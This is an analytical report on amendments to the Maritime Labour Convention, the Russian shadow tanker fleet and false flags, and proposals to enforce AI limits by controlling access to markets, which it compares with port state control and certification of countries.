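Members have amended the convention's Code five times. Arnette gives the dates for the first four sets of amendments, and Mathew (2025), in *Maritime Labour Convention (MLC) 2006*, gives the expected date for the fifth.

| Approved | In force | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 18 January 2017 | Guarantees for abandonment, death and long-term disability |
| 2016 | 8 January 2019 | Harassment and bullying; extension of expiring labour certificates by up to five months |
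| 2018 | 26 December 2020 | Contracts and wages continue while pirates hold a sailor captive |
| 2022 | 23 December 2024 | Prompt repatriation; urgent medical care ashore; better food and water |
| 2025 | 23 December 2027 (expected) | Shore leave; costs of the journey home; violence and harassment |

The International Labour Conference's *Amendments of 2022 to the Maritime Labour Convention, 2006* (2022) require members to "facilitate the prompt repatriation" of sailors, including abandoned ones. Port states, flag states and sailors' home countries must also cooperate to protect the rights of any replacement crew. Otherwise, a port that needs someone to look after the ship may let one stranded crew leave only when another arrives to take its place. Proof of insurance must now name the registered owner if different from the shipowner, which should make it a little easier to find who is responsible.

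The 2022 amendments also respond to failures during the pandemic. Each member state must promptly let sailors ashore if they need immediate medical care. A broader provision, that governments should not cite public health as a reason to stop sailors from disembarking, is only in the non-binding part of the Code.

The 2025 amendments have the same gap. They give sailors a binding right to go ashore without a visa while their ship is in port. Officials may refuse on grounds of public health, safety or order but must explain why, according to the text reprinted in the Hong Kong Marine Department's *Amendments to the Maritime Labour Convention, 2006* (2025). Members must help sailors get home whatever flag their ship flies, and owners must pay for their travel, food, accommodation, necessary medical treatment and up to 30 kg of luggage. The recognition of sailors as key workers, which unions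 had wanted after 2020, is again only guidance. A government that closed its borders in another pandemic would have somewhat less legal justification than before but would still face no penalty.

Neither set of amendments raises the four-month limit on wages or requires port inspectors to confirm with the insurer that a guarantee is genuine. Some members have also not yet accepted earlier amendments. Arnette lists China, Iran and Belize among the countries where at least one set of amendments is not in force.

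In April 2026 the IMO's legal committee backed an Indian proposal to draft a model procedure for abandonment cases, with deadlines for flag states, port states and sailors' home countries. The procedure would come with a secure online system for checking guarantees and sharing reports, according to India Shipping News' *India gets measures adopted on Seafarers Abandonment at IMO* (2026). An inspector in Las Palmas could use the system to spot a forged certificate in minutes if insurers and flag states kept it up to date.

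## Ships that avoid inspection, 2022 to 2026

Port inspectors can only board ships that come into port. For most shipowners, avoiding strict ports would cost far more than treating the crew properly. Since 2022, though, sanctions on Russian, Iranian and Venezuelan oil have created a profitable trade for tankers that never need to call at a European port.

### A trade that bypasses strict ports

At the end of 2022 the G7 countries and the European Union imposed a price cap on Russian crude oil. Companies in those countries could ship or insure a cargo only if it sold at or below the cap. The EU also stopped buying most seaborne Russian crude. To sell at a higher price, Russia needed buyers elsewhere and tankers that could operate without Western insurance.

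The ships now known as the shadow fleet are mostly old tankers that carry sanctioned cargo under obscure ownership and doubtful flags. Iran and North Korea had used such ships for 15 to 20 years, according to *Countering Shadow Fleet Activity through Flag State Reform*, a paper from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. Russia's exports made the business much larger. A 2023 IMO resolution defines the fleet by what the ships do, such as dodging sanctions, safety rules or insurance costs, so a ship does not necessarily belong to it just because a Western government has sanctioned it, as Cavalcanti de Mello Filho notes.

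Suppose a 20-year-old tanker loads crude at Primorsk, a Russian port on the Baltic, and takes it to India. It sails through the Danish straits and past Germany, the Netherlands and Britain. All of these countries have experienced inspectors, but foreign ships have a right to pass through their waters, and they cannot use their port-state powers unless the ship enters one of their ports. Russia has no wish to delay its own exports, and the Paris MoU has suspended its membership. India has inspectors too, but a government that wants cheap oil has little reason to hold up the ship that brings it. The owner can also transfer the cargo to another tanker at sea, so the ship that unloads in India has never been to Russia.

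In the earlier model of an owner's choice, this tanker almost never calls at ports that enforce the Convention, so poor conditions on board cost its owner almost nothing.

### How many ships

The insurer Allianz estimated in 2025 that the shadow fleet had about 600 tankers, or 17% of the world's total, and had been in more than 50 incidents. That implies only about 3,500 tankers worldwide, so Allianz presumably left out small ones. EU Insider's *Europe Agrees to Board More Shadow-Fleet Tankers* reports that by December 2026 Britain had sanctioned 655 of the ships that serve Russia and the EU had sanctioned 677, and that experts believed hundreds more were sailing. Schuler (2026) reports in *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands* that the IMO's separate count of ships under false flags rose from 529 in April to 587 in November.

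| Source | Ships | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| Allianz, 2025 | about 600 | Tankers in the shadow fleet of any country |
| British sanctions, December 2026 | 655 | Ships that Britain has linked to Russia's fleet |
| EU sanctions, December 2026 | 677 | Ships that the EU has linked to Russia's fleet |
| IMO database, November 2026 | 587 | Ships of any kind reported under a false flag |

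Governments add ships to their sanctions lists one at a time, so the lists grow when officials work faster, even if the fleet stays the same size. The British and EU lists presumably overlap a great deal. The IMO's count depends on reports from nearly 40 countries whose flags had been misused. It includes ships that have nothing to do with sanctioned oil and leaves out shadow tankers with a genuine registration.

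To estimate the size of the whole fleet, analysts have to judge each tanker by signs such as its age, owner, insurance, port calls and gaps in its tracking signal. The total depends on how many of these signs they require before counting a ship. A total between 600 and a little over 1,000 seems plausible, which is less than 1% of the world's merchant ships but a large share of its bigger tankers. France's defence minister, Catherine Vautrin, says the fleet carries 80% of Russia's oil exports.

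### From lax registers to fake ones

Shadow tankers often began under well-known open registries. When Western governments pressed these registries to remove such ships, the owners looked for less demanding registries. Liberia struck off tankers belonging to Sovcomflot, Russia's state shipping company, and Gabon quickly registered them. Intershipping Services, a private company in the United Arab Emirates, has run Gabon's register since 2018. By 2024 the register was the fastest-growing in the world by tonnage. Britain and the EU sanctioned Intershipping Services in July 2025, but Cavalcanti de Mello Filho saw no sign that it had changed how it worked.

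The shipping journal Lloyd's List uses the term "flags of deceit" for flag states that deliberately help the shadow fleet to operate. Gabon, Comoros, Cameroon and the Cook Islands may be or have been among them. These states can earn very little from it. About 50 ageing tankers in the Russian trade joined the Cook Islands register in 2024, but the government's 2023–24 budget projected only NZ$66,000 a year in revenue from the register. Most of the tankers probably arrived after that projection was made, so the true figure may have been higher.

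An owner whose ship loses one flag can get another within days, according to RUSI, which thinks this flag-hopping peaked in 2025. Thirteen registries, including those of Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands, share a database of problem ships, and the group expelled the Cook Islands in 2025. But no rule requires a registry to consult the database or to tell others why it struck a ship off. Each time a ship changes flag, a government trying to stop it has to start again with the new flag state.

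A ship database listed the tanker Sun under false flags of Timor-Leste and Benin in 2025, and its claimed registration from 2026 was Cameroonian, according to FleetLeaks' *EU Stops Sixth Shadow Fleet Tanker Suspected of False Flag* (2026). Its owner and manager are in Turkey. EU naval forces boarded it in the Mediterranean in August 2026 while it was sailing empty from the Russian port of Novorossiysk.

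An owner who uses a false flag does not need a willing government. Some owners forge a certificate from a real registry. Others buy one from a fake registry, which may have a convincing website and claim to act for a country's maritime authority. Some ships have claimed the flags of countries that do not run an international register. RUSI cites a study by the data company Windward that found nearly 40% of tankers linked to Iran used false flags. Fraudsters also sell insurance papers. Ro Marine, a sham Norwegian insurer, offered oil tankers cover without the money to pay claims.

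More recently, Ukraine has warned that shadow tankers are moving to the Russian flag. Their owners give up some disguise, but the ships gain a genuine nationality and a government that may send warships to protect them.

### What a false flag does to a ship's legal position

A ship has a country's nationality only if that country grants it. If a fraudster abroad issues a certificate in Benin's name, Benin has not granted its nationality, and the ship is stateless. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho concludes that any state may enforce its laws against such a ship, since no flag state has exclusive jurisdiction over it. Under Article 110 of UNCLOS, a warship may board a foreign ship on the high seas if there are reasonable grounds to suspect that the ship has no nationality.

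In April 2025, Estonia detained the Kiwala, a tanker flying Djibouti's flag. The authorities said the ship was not on Djibouti's register, treated it as stateless and denied it freedom of navigation.

A stateless ship may be allowed to sail on after a navy boards it. On 1 December 2026 Spanish sailors from an EU naval mission boarded the Soufia 1, a tanker under EU sanctions, in the Arabian Sea with 24 crew and no cargo. They photographed its registration papers, confirmed that it had no valid flag, and let it go. gCaptain's *EU Releases Stateless Shadow Fleet Tanker Following Landmark Indian Ocean Boarding* (2026) explains that Article 110 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea allows a navy to check a ship's nationality but does not automatically allow it to seize the ship for breaching sanctions. To do that, the navy needs to show that the ship has broken another law that applies to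 it there. A foreign owner whose tanker is crossing the Arabian Sea may not have broken any law that Spain can enforce.

When a ship sails under a false flag, the crew lose more than the owner does, because they have no flag state to turn to. Any labour certificate or proof of insurance on board may also be false.

### Can other countries ignore a genuine flag?

A tanker properly registered in Gabon is not stateless, even if Gabon supervises it carelessly. On the usual view, other states can only report the problem to Gabon and wait. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho argues, however, that international law gives a flag state exclusive jurisdiction so that it will keep order on its ships, and that if it plainly does not intend to, it cannot use that jurisdiction to stop other states from protecting themselves. The ship would keep its nationality, but other states could act against it despite the flag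 state's objection.

The main obstacle is *Saiga (No 2)*, in which the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that states cannot reject a ship's flag because the ship lacks a genuine link to the flag state. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho argues that the tribunal confused whether a registration is valid with whether other states must respect the flag state's exclusive jurisdiction. The tribunal had relied on governments' decision to drop a phrase about recognition from the 1958 Convention on the High Seas. According to the article, El Salvador proposed the deletion because it was concerned about sovereignty over registration, and nobody discussed what to do about a state that fails to control its ships.

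This is a reasonable reading of the drafting history, but the older precedents give it less support. In the 1820s Britain authorised its navy to seize armed Greek merchant ships attacking British trade, and in 1854 France refused to recognise a Swiss maritime flag. Both complained that the flag state was unable to control its ships, and Britain's order described the Greek authorities as "however willing". The article says the law should now focus on whether a flag state is unwilling, which is harder to prove. It recommends sending formal reports to the flag state and contacting senior diplomats first, partly because a small government may not know what its private registry company is doing.

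Another risk is that other countries would use the same argument. If France can decide that Gabon's flag does not count, China could decide the same about Panama's during a dispute over canal ports. A few well-documented refusals might do little harm, but if many states chose which flags to respect, ordinary ships would lose protection too.

### Striking ships off and boarding them

Diplomatic pressure has led registries to remove many ships. Panama has struck off more than 650 since 2019, and Barbados has also responded well. RUSI lists eight smaller registries, including those of Cameroon, Gambia, Honduras and Sierra Leone, that have taken in shadow tankers. Striking a ship off raises the owner's costs but does not take the ship out of service. It can also leave the crew worse off by pushing the ship from a registry that has some interest in its reputation to one that has none.

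Several northern European countries also ask passing tankers to show proof of insurance. By July 2025 Britain had reportedly questioned 343 ships in the Channel, about 40 a month. The scheme is voluntary, so it works best on owners who want to use European ports later. In August 2025 the Blue, a tanker carrying Russian crude to India under a false Benin flag, appeared off Ireland, apparently to avoid being questioned in the Channel.

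In 2026 governments increasingly used force. Royal Marines boarded the Cameroon-flagged Smyrtos in the English Channel on 14 June, Britain's first seizure of a shadow fleet tanker, according to The Maritime Executive's *Britain Seizes its First Shadow Fleet Tanker* (2026). EU forces boarded the Sun in August, their sixth boarding in recent months, according to Schuler's *EU Forces Board Sixth Suspected Russian Shadow Fleet Tanker* (2026). France boarded six ships in the year to December. European countries had seized more than a dozen tankers since January, according to MarineLink's *Western Allies Consider More Ship Boardings to Disrupt Russian Shadow Fleet* (2026), but their navies lacked the ships and sailors for frequent inspections.

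A dozen seizures from a fleet of about 650 is a risk of roughly 2% a year. If a tanker is worth $30 million and a seizure means losing it permanently, the expected loss is about $600,000 a year, or $1,600 a day. An owner who earns several thousand dollars a day extra by carrying sanctioned oil would still have a net gain.

On 4 December 2026 ministers and officials from around 40 countries met in Paris, and about half of the governments signed a statement promising more boardings and inspections. Some also plan national schemes to check the insurance of ships in their waters. The agreement creates no new power to seize ships and sets no timetable, according to gCaptain's *More Than 20 Nations Agree to Step Up Boardings* (2026). The United States sent a team but did not sign. EU governments are negotiating further sanctions that would cover more than 70 additional tankers and ban ships insured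 in Russia. All 27 members have to agree, and some oppose parts of the proposal.

Russia has made it riskier to board its ships. It sent a fighter jet in May 2025 after Estonia tried to divert a tanker, and it later detained a Greek-owned tanker that was leaving an Estonian port. As more of the fleet moves to the Russian flag, European navies will have fewer stateless ships to board and more reason to fear a confrontation.

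### Reforming the registries

The IMO adopted guidelines in April 2026 that ask registries to check applicants more carefully and keep better records of owners. RUSI doubts that the IMO can make countries change, because its audits of member states do not oblige them to fix the problems found. RUSI would rather use the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons of mass destruction.

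More than 200 countries and territories take part in the FATF's system. They must freeze the assets of people and companies under UN sanctions over weapons proliferation, and prevent anyone from providing services to them. RUSI argues that these standards already cover ship registries, because a ship is an asset and registration is a service. Evaluators would check whether each country finds out who owns a ship, compares the owner with sanctions lists, verifies the ship's insurance and supervises any private company that runs the register. A country that did badly could be put on the FATF's grey list, which makes banks and investors warier of doing business there. Regional evaluators have already started to assess registers. In 2024 they found the Marshall Islands register well regulated and told Nauru to review its own urgently.

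The threat should influence a government that earns very little from its register, because trouble with foreign banks could cost it far more. But the FATF's rules cover only UN sanctions, and the UN has not sanctioned Russian oil. RUSI expects better checks to expose Russian shadow tankers as well, but a registry could do every check, discover that an owner is under British and EU sanctions only, and still register the ship without breaking the rules. The plan also has less effect on a fake registry, which has no government behind it to grade. RUSI's partial answer is to hold countries responsible for registry companies based on their territory.

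### The American inquiry

In May 2025 the US Federal Maritime Commission, which regulates ocean shipping in American foreign trade, opened an inquiry into flags of convenience. The commission is examining whether foreign countries' registration practices create unfavourable conditions for shipping in American trade. It was concerned about a "race to the bottom" in which countries lower their standards to attract ships, according to gCaptain's *U.S. FMC Launches Investigation Into Flags of Convenience Amid Growing Safety Concerns* (2025). It took public comments until 20 August 2025.

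The commission's new chairman, Laura DiBella, testified about the inquiry to a House subcommittee on 3 June 2026. She said the commission was reviewing the comments and "determining appropriate next steps" (*Testimony of Chairman DiBella Before Congress*). It does not seem to have announced a finding or a remedy since.

Any remedy would probably have little direct effect on the shadow fleet, because those tankers avoid American ports. It could affect the large open registries, whose ships carry much of America's trade. Although the commission is investigating registries like Panama's, its chairman, DiBella, has objected to China's inspections of Panama-flagged ships, as The Maritime Executive's *FMC Chair Concerned China is Weaponizing Inspections of Panama-Flag Ships* reports.

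### Did port control drive these ships away?

The shadow fleet may be a sign that port control succeeded. Owners who wanted to evade the rules could no longer do so in the main market, so they left it and now face fewer customers, poor insurance and the risk of seizure. Nearly all other merchant ships still trade where inspectors can board them.

This view fits the timing poorly, because ports had enforced the labour convention for more than nine years before the price cap, and the fleet expanded after the cap. Owners moved their tankers into the trade because sanctioned oil paid well, and there is little sign that inspections of wages or cabins influenced them much. Port control may have contributed indirectly, by giving Liberia and Panama reputations that they wanted to protect when Western governments asked them to remove ships from their registers.

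Some of the worst ships still call at European ports. The detention rate in the Paris MoU region has been rising, and inspectors there inspected ships flagged in Cameroon and Comoros 392 times between 2023 and 2025. According to Maritime Logistics Professional's *Paris MoU Tackles Fraudulent Certificates* (2026), the Paris MoU's committee acknowledged in May 2026 that port state control can do little about ships that deliberately avoid the region. The committee is preparing guidance for inspectors who suspect that a ship's registration is false.

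On the less favourable view, shipping has split into an inspected fleet and an uninspected one, and crews in the uninspected fleet are worst off. If so, inspection results can improve even if the world's ships do not. Suppose 1,000 ships call at strict ports and 100 of them treat their crews badly. Sanctions then lead 100 ships, 60 of them bad, to stop calling there. The share of bad ships falls from 10% to about 4% among the remaining 900, but there are still 100 bad ships in total, and inspectors can no longer board 60 of them.

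This view fits the oil trade better, though "uninspected" is too strong. Shadow tankers still unload in countries such as India and China, which have their own port inspectors, and Chinese officers detain ships more often than most. The claim about crews is plausible but has little direct evidence. Abandonment has risen steeply since 2022, and shadow tankers use several of the flags with the most cases for their size. But the average case involves about 15 sailors, compared with 24 on the Soufia 1, so many abandoned ships are probably smaller cargo vessels. Some crews on shadow tankers may even earn good wages, because the trade is profitable and the work is risky.

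Researchers could test whether port control drove owners out of Europe by following individual ships, which keep the same IMO number when they change name or flag. If it did, the ships that left should have had unusually many detentions beforehand, and old bulk carriers should have left along with the tankers. If sanctions caused the move, tankers with good records should have left too, soon after the price cap or after being sanctioned themselves.

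To tell whether crews are worse off, researchers would need to compare pay, injuries and abandonment on the same ships before and after they began avoiding inspection. Port records cannot provide this comparison, but unions and recruitment agencies could survey sailors who have worked on both inspected ships and ships that avoid inspection. Naval boarding parties that photograph a tanker's registration papers could, with little extra effort, also photograph its wage accounts and ask the crew in private when they were last paid.

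An end to the sanctions would be the clearest test of whether tankers left ordinary trade for higher earnings or to avoid inspection. Those that left for the earnings would have a reason to return if they could still pass an inspection, while owners who mainly wanted to avoid inspectors would stay away.

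## Proposals to enforce AI limits through market access, 2023 to 2026

A country that limits artificial intelligence (AI) may lose business to one that does not, much as countries that required higher wages at sea lost ships to Panama and Liberia. Since 2023, researchers have proposed countering this with market-access enforcement, which lets sellers into a market only if they meet a rule, wherever they are based. Port state control is one example, and some of the AI proposals explicitly draw on shipping.

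### What the limits would cover

Limits on AI can apply to training, to sale and use, or to delegation. Training limits restrict building powerful models. Most proposals set them by the amount of computation used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps a chip performs. Limits on sale and use restrict which systems a company may offer and what its customers may do with them. Limits on delegation restrict how far companies or governments may hand decisions to AI, for example by requiring a person to approve every dismissal or military strike.

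A company can get round a training limit by training its model abroad and selling it at home. A limit on sales is harder to escape because it applies to everyone who sells in the country. A limit on delegating decisions to AI binds only organisations in the country that sets it, and their foreign competitors may work faster and more cheaply. Customs officers cannot tell from a shipment of shoes whether a manager or an AI model set the factory's shifts. The proposals below concentrate on training and sales.

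The proposals differ on how large a training run has to be before it needs control. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found that suggested thresholds for international agreements ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference.

In United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (2026), Tshilidzi Marwala warns that developers might move to avoid safety audits, and compares them to merchants who avoided a king's tax by docking a few miles along the coast. Marwala gives no example of a developer that has moved for this reason.

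A further problem with limits on dangerous models is that a country that stops training them gets little protection if another country trains them. By contrast, a country that raised wages at sea at least protected the sailors who stayed on its ships. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if only the United States and China paused, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years. josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, also argues that a slowdown by one country would not work, even though a poll that October found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast.

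### Nussbaum's comparison with offshore finance

In *Offshore*, Nussbaum (2023) expects AI companies to escape regulation the way money launderers and tax evaders do. Offshore finance spreads a business across so many countries that no single authority can see or reach all of it.

Nussbaum imagines a company that wants to sell election misinformation to a political party in a neighbouring country, although its own country's law forbids this. A holding company in Bermuda could run a model licensed from an Irish firm. The training data could come from a country with weak privacy law, the computing power could come from a data centre in Brazil, and the profits could go to a shell company in Guernsey. Each country would see only part of the business, and that part might be legal there.

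AI and illicit finance pose similar enforcement problems. Both move at electronic speed, and their assets are hard to find or seize across borders. Investigators need help from several governments, some of which compete for the business. Jurisdictions within a country compete too, as when American states attract companies and trusts with lenient laws. Nussbaum notes that large firms with much to lose owned the best AI systems in 2023, but expects models to become smaller and spread to organisations with less to lose.

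Nussbaum argues that if governments cannot control the owners of ships, they should find it even harder to control the owners of software. Ships are massive and easy to track, yet their owners have used flags of convenience to build a worldwide system for avoiding safety rules, taxes and labour standards.

Nussbaum also draws the suggested remedies from finance. Governments could make large technology companies police their customers, as banks must, and could set up cross-border task forces. Journalists, whistleblowers and campaign groups would expose the worst abuses. Nussbaum admits that these measures may not work very well, since money laundering remains a major problem despite similar efforts.

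The argument about ships is weaker than it looks, because port control depends mainly on ships having to unload, whatever flag they fly, and only partly on their being large and visible. A government's ability to enforce limits on an AI company therefore depends on whether the company needs something the government controls, such as customers or chips, as well as on how easily the company can move its software.

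In Nussbaum's own example, the political party that buys the misinformation is in a country whose authorities could punish it. Nussbaum also mentions that OpenAI temporarily cut off access to ChatGPT in Italy over regulatory questions, so a national regulator can affect a foreign company. But a small operator with no reputation or assets in Italy would have had less reason to comply, and officials might never have noticed it.

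### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, are more hopeful about using markets to enforce limits. Their plan leaves out military and intelligence systems and focuses on frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models capable enough to endanger public safety. In its strictest form it works as follows:

1. A group of countries sets up an International AI Organization (IAIO), which writes minimum standards together with national regulators.
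2. Each country puts the standards into its own law and enforces them on its own companies.
3. The IAIO checks whether the country's law meets the standards and whether its regulators can enforce it. If so, it certifies the country, but not individual companies or models.
4. Certified countries refuse imports whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries.
5. They also withhold specialised chips and other inputs for AI from uncertified countries.
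6. A country must apply these bans to keep its own certificate.

The standards could require each country to license models trained with more than about 10²⁴ FLOP, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data centres would have to turn away unlicensed customers. A country without a capable regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor companies on its behalf.

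In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest that the plan might begin with a few major countries, whose trade rules would then give others a reason to join.

Trager and colleagues proposed certifying countries partly to protect companies' secrets. To judge whether a model is safe, an inspector may need to know how the company built it, and a foreign inspector could pass that information to a rival. Under the plan, American regulators would inspect American companies and Chinese regulators would inspect Chinese ones.

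The scheme therefore depends on national governments, the AI equivalent of flag states. A government that wants to help its leading company could pass a good law and enforce it weakly. *Local detours on a narrow path* (2025), a critique of a different treaty proposal, uses cases from Chinese technology, finance and energy policy to show how enforcement can fail inside a country. The IAIO would assess each country's capacity to enforce its rules, but without seeing the models it might struggle to tell whether a country with no known violations had enforced its rules well or had been lucky.

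### A cure for free-riding, and its danger

Trade bans often fail because the country that applies a ban bears the cost while every country shares the benefit, so each would rather leave it to others. The sixth step is meant to solve this. A country that ignores the ban loses its own certificate, and the other members' laws then shut out its AI products too. The penalty would apply unless governments found the political will to stop it, whereas an ordinary agreement requires political will to punish a country that breaks the rules.

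Trager and colleagues warn that enforcing AI limits through market access could backfire if a key market left the agreement. Other countries might follow, and the agreement could weaken to a version without compulsory bans or collapse altogether.

Suppose a country gains $10 billion a year from AI trade with certified countries, $6 billion of it from one large market. It could gain another $2 billion from trade with uncertified countries, but only by giving up its certificate. If the large market leaves the scheme, the country can keep that $6 billion only by giving up its certificate too.

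| | Yearly gain if it stays certified | Yearly gain if it gives up its certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Large market is in the scheme | $10 billion | $2 billion |
| Large market has left | $4 billion | $8 billion |

The rule that kept the country in the scheme now gives it a reason to leave, and its departure makes leaving more attractive for the next country.

The Maritime Labour Convention avoids this danger because it requires less of its members. The United States has never joined, but a member's port, such as Rotterdam, does not have to refuse ships that also trade with an American port, such as Houston. Other countries have therefore never had to choose between the convention and American trade.

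This solution also assumes that the IAIO would withdraw certificates from powerful countries. Withdrawing a small country's certificate would do the others little harm, but withdrawing the United States' or China's would disrupt most of the world's trade in AI. Trager and colleagues expect powerful states to disagree, and consider reserving board seats for those with the most advanced AI industries. That might persuade them to join, but would also give them influence over decisions about their own certificates.

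### Inspecting the country or the ship

Trager and colleagues model their proposed International AI Organization partly on the IMO and its audits of member states. The IMO cannot punish anyone, but they argue that its findings influence governments because other countries' ports can detain or refuse a failing state's ships. This overstates the audits' influence, since port inspectors mostly act on what they find aboard.

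Aviation is a closer model. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how countries oversee their airlines, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes its own assessments against the same standards. If a country fails, the FAA can stop that country's airlines from flying to the United States, including airlines that are safe.

Article V(7) of the Maritime Labour Convention forbids ports to favour ships from non-member countries, so inspectors examine the ship rather than the country whose flag it flies.

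| | Labour convention | Proposed AI certification |
|---|---|---|
| What officials check | The ship in port | The country's laws and regulators |
| Well-run ship or company from outside | May trade if it passes inspection | Loses access |
| Badly run ship or company from a member country | The port can detain the ship | Keeps access unless its own regulator acts |
| Member that does not enforce the rules | Faces criticism at most | Loses its certificate |

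Inspecting each ship is fairer to careful owners than certifying countries, and harder for careless governments to frustrate. But inspectors can learn much about a ship's condition by boarding it, while they may learn little from an AI product about how its developer trained it. Certifying countries therefore suits limits on training better than limits on sales, where officials can at least test the product. It also fills a gap in the convention, which has no penalty for a port state that fails to do its part, as crews discovered in 2020.

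Marwala's proposal is closer to the shipping model. Before selling a model, developers would need a "governance passport" recording how they trained, tested and monitored it. The passport would work much like a ship's labour certificate and have the same weakness, since inspectors would still need a way to detect false entries. Scholefield and colleagues compare Trager's plan with the EU's AI Act. But the Act bars systems that break its rules, wherever they come from, so it too is closer to Article V(7).

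Trager and colleagues offer some evidence that certifying countries works. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. The FATF found that 76% of countries complied with its anti-money-laundering recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. Better aircraft must explain much of the fall in accidents. The FATF figures measure compliance, not how much money criminals launder, which Trager and colleagues acknowledge is hard to assess. They also cite a 2022 review by Steven Hoffman and others, which found that most treaties had failed to produce their intended effects but that those dealing with trade or finance were more likely to succeed. This is encouraging, although trade treaties may simply address easier problems.

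### Would the bans be legal?

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally forbid a member to treat one member's goods worse than another's, which an import ban on uncertified countries would do. In an appendix, Trager and colleagues argue that the ban would probably still be lawful. The main agreements on goods and services allow restrictions that are necessary to protect life or health, provided these are not arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism, and make exceptions for a country's essential security interests. The agreement on technical barriers to trade favours rules based on international standards, which the IAIO could supply. Lawyers debate whether WTO law covers AI at all, but Trager and colleagues assume that it does.

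To decide whether a restriction is necessary, a WTO panel considers four things:

- how important the public interest behind it is
- how much the restriction contributes to that interest
- how much it restricts trade
- whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available

Trager and colleagues think the dangers of AI easily satisfy the first test and would help to justify a severe restriction. Whether the bans meet the tests of contribution and alternatives depends on how governments design them. Trager and colleagues expect the bans to pass if they reduce risk effectively, but nobody has tried such a scheme, so it is uncertain whether they would.

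The question of alternatives looks hardest. A careful company in an uncertified country could argue that the importing country should examine its model instead of banning it because of its origin. In 1998 the WTO's appeal judges accepted a similar complaint about a US ban on shrimp from countries without certified protection for sea turtles, which applied even when fishermen used the same turtle-safe methods as Americans. In 2001 the judges upheld a more flexible version of the scheme.

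Certified countries could make their ban easier to defend by exempting companies that pass an inspection. But a government whose best companies can get exemptions would have less reason to seek a certificate, and foreign inspectors would again need access to the secrets that the plan tries to protect. The ban on exporting chips may be easier to justify, because governments can more plausibly claim that it protects their security.

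### Four ways the competition could end

Lancieri (2025) argues in *AI regulation* that governments have to balance two risks. Companies can exploit any differences between countries that governments tolerate, but they lose the savings from selling one product everywhere if each government insists on its own rules.

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe this as a game. A government first decides whether to regulate, and companies then comply or evade. If they evade, the government can tolerate it or enforce its rules more firmly, perhaps by applying them to conduct abroad. Companies may then leave the market, as Google and Meta left China. With many governments playing at once, the game can end in four ways:

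- **Multiple local regimes.** Countries keep different rules and accept some evasion.
- **International harmonisation.** Governments agree on common rules or recognise one another's.
- **Unilateral imposition.** One large market's rules spread because companies prefer to make a single product. Apple, for example, switched to USB-C chargers worldwide after the EU required them.
- **Global fragmentation.** Rules differ so much that companies make separate products or abandon some markets.

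The labour convention combines harmonised standards with enforcement by individual ports. Lancieri and colleagues think AI regulation is heading for fragmentation, with some cooperation among allies. They consider worldwide harmonisation unlikely in the short to medium term and do not expect EU rules to spread everywhere. One reason is an American executive order of January 2025 that cancelled several safety and transparency measures. They see the order as a possible invitation for companies to move to the United States.

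The countries that offered shipowners weak rules were mostly small, and their ships needed other countries' ports. A superpower with light AI rules has an enormous market of its own, so losing access to other markets puts less pressure on it, which is a serious problem for the certification plan.

Countries may also form trading blocs that have little to do with safety. *US AI take-sides push risks tech split, seen as futile gamble* (Qi and Yin, 2026) cites a Reuters report on a draft American letter warning dozens of countries that they could not belong to a US-led AI coalition if they also joined China's framework. Qi and Yin write for a Chinese state newspaper and are hostile to the policy, but their account of the letter comes from Reuters. Such a coalition rewards political loyalty with access, and a country could join without limiting AI at all.

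### The case for letting countries compete

Some people want AI companies to have flags of convenience. Human Progress' *Will the US Be a Safe Harbor for AI—Or a Roadblock?*, first published in July 2025, recommends Singapore, Estonia, the United Arab Emirates and El Salvador to AI start-ups as flags of convenience. It says America's share of world shipping capacity fell from 50% in the 1950s to 0.57% today, and warns that licensing AI could drive the AI industry away too. On this view, governments serve companies better when they compete for them, just as restaurants serve diners better when they have rivals, while regulation mainly protects established firms.

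The point about established firms has some merit. Marwala, who wants stronger rules, also notes that large companies can afford lawyers for dozens of legal systems, while small companies often cannot. A single international standard might therefore help start-ups more than a patchwork of national laws.

The restaurant comparison works less well because a diner who gets a bad meal can go elsewhere, while a person harmed by an AI system in another country did not choose the system or the government that allowed it. Sailors were in a similar position when owners chose a flag for them. Most of the attractions on the list are low taxes, quick registration and good infrastructure, and countries could go on competing over these while applying the same safety rules, as Estonia already does within the EU.

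### Treaties and the countries that stay out

Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty. Government safety institutes would examine each model above a computing threshold during its development, and auditors would check the developer's security and management. Member states would have to pause development if the institutes found an unacceptable risk. Both the United States and China would need to join. The treaty's listed provisions contain no sanctions against countries that stay out, though Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and a share in AI's benefits the most promising ways to persuade them to join.

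The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues work, has drafted a much stricter agreement. It aims to prevent superintelligence, AI far better than people at every mental task, which MIRI thinks would probably cause human extinction. The agreement's 15 articles, described in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), would require members to ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, monitor training above 10²² FLOP, and move any group of more than 16 advanced chips (16 were worth about $500,000 in 2025) into monitored facilities.

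Members would restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement. Under Article I, they must "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to stop outsiders from developing superintelligence. Article I of an earlier text, *If Anyone Builds It*, reserves ownership of potentially dangerous chips and chip factories for members. The main commercial reason to join is that members could use AI infrastructure for permitted purposes.

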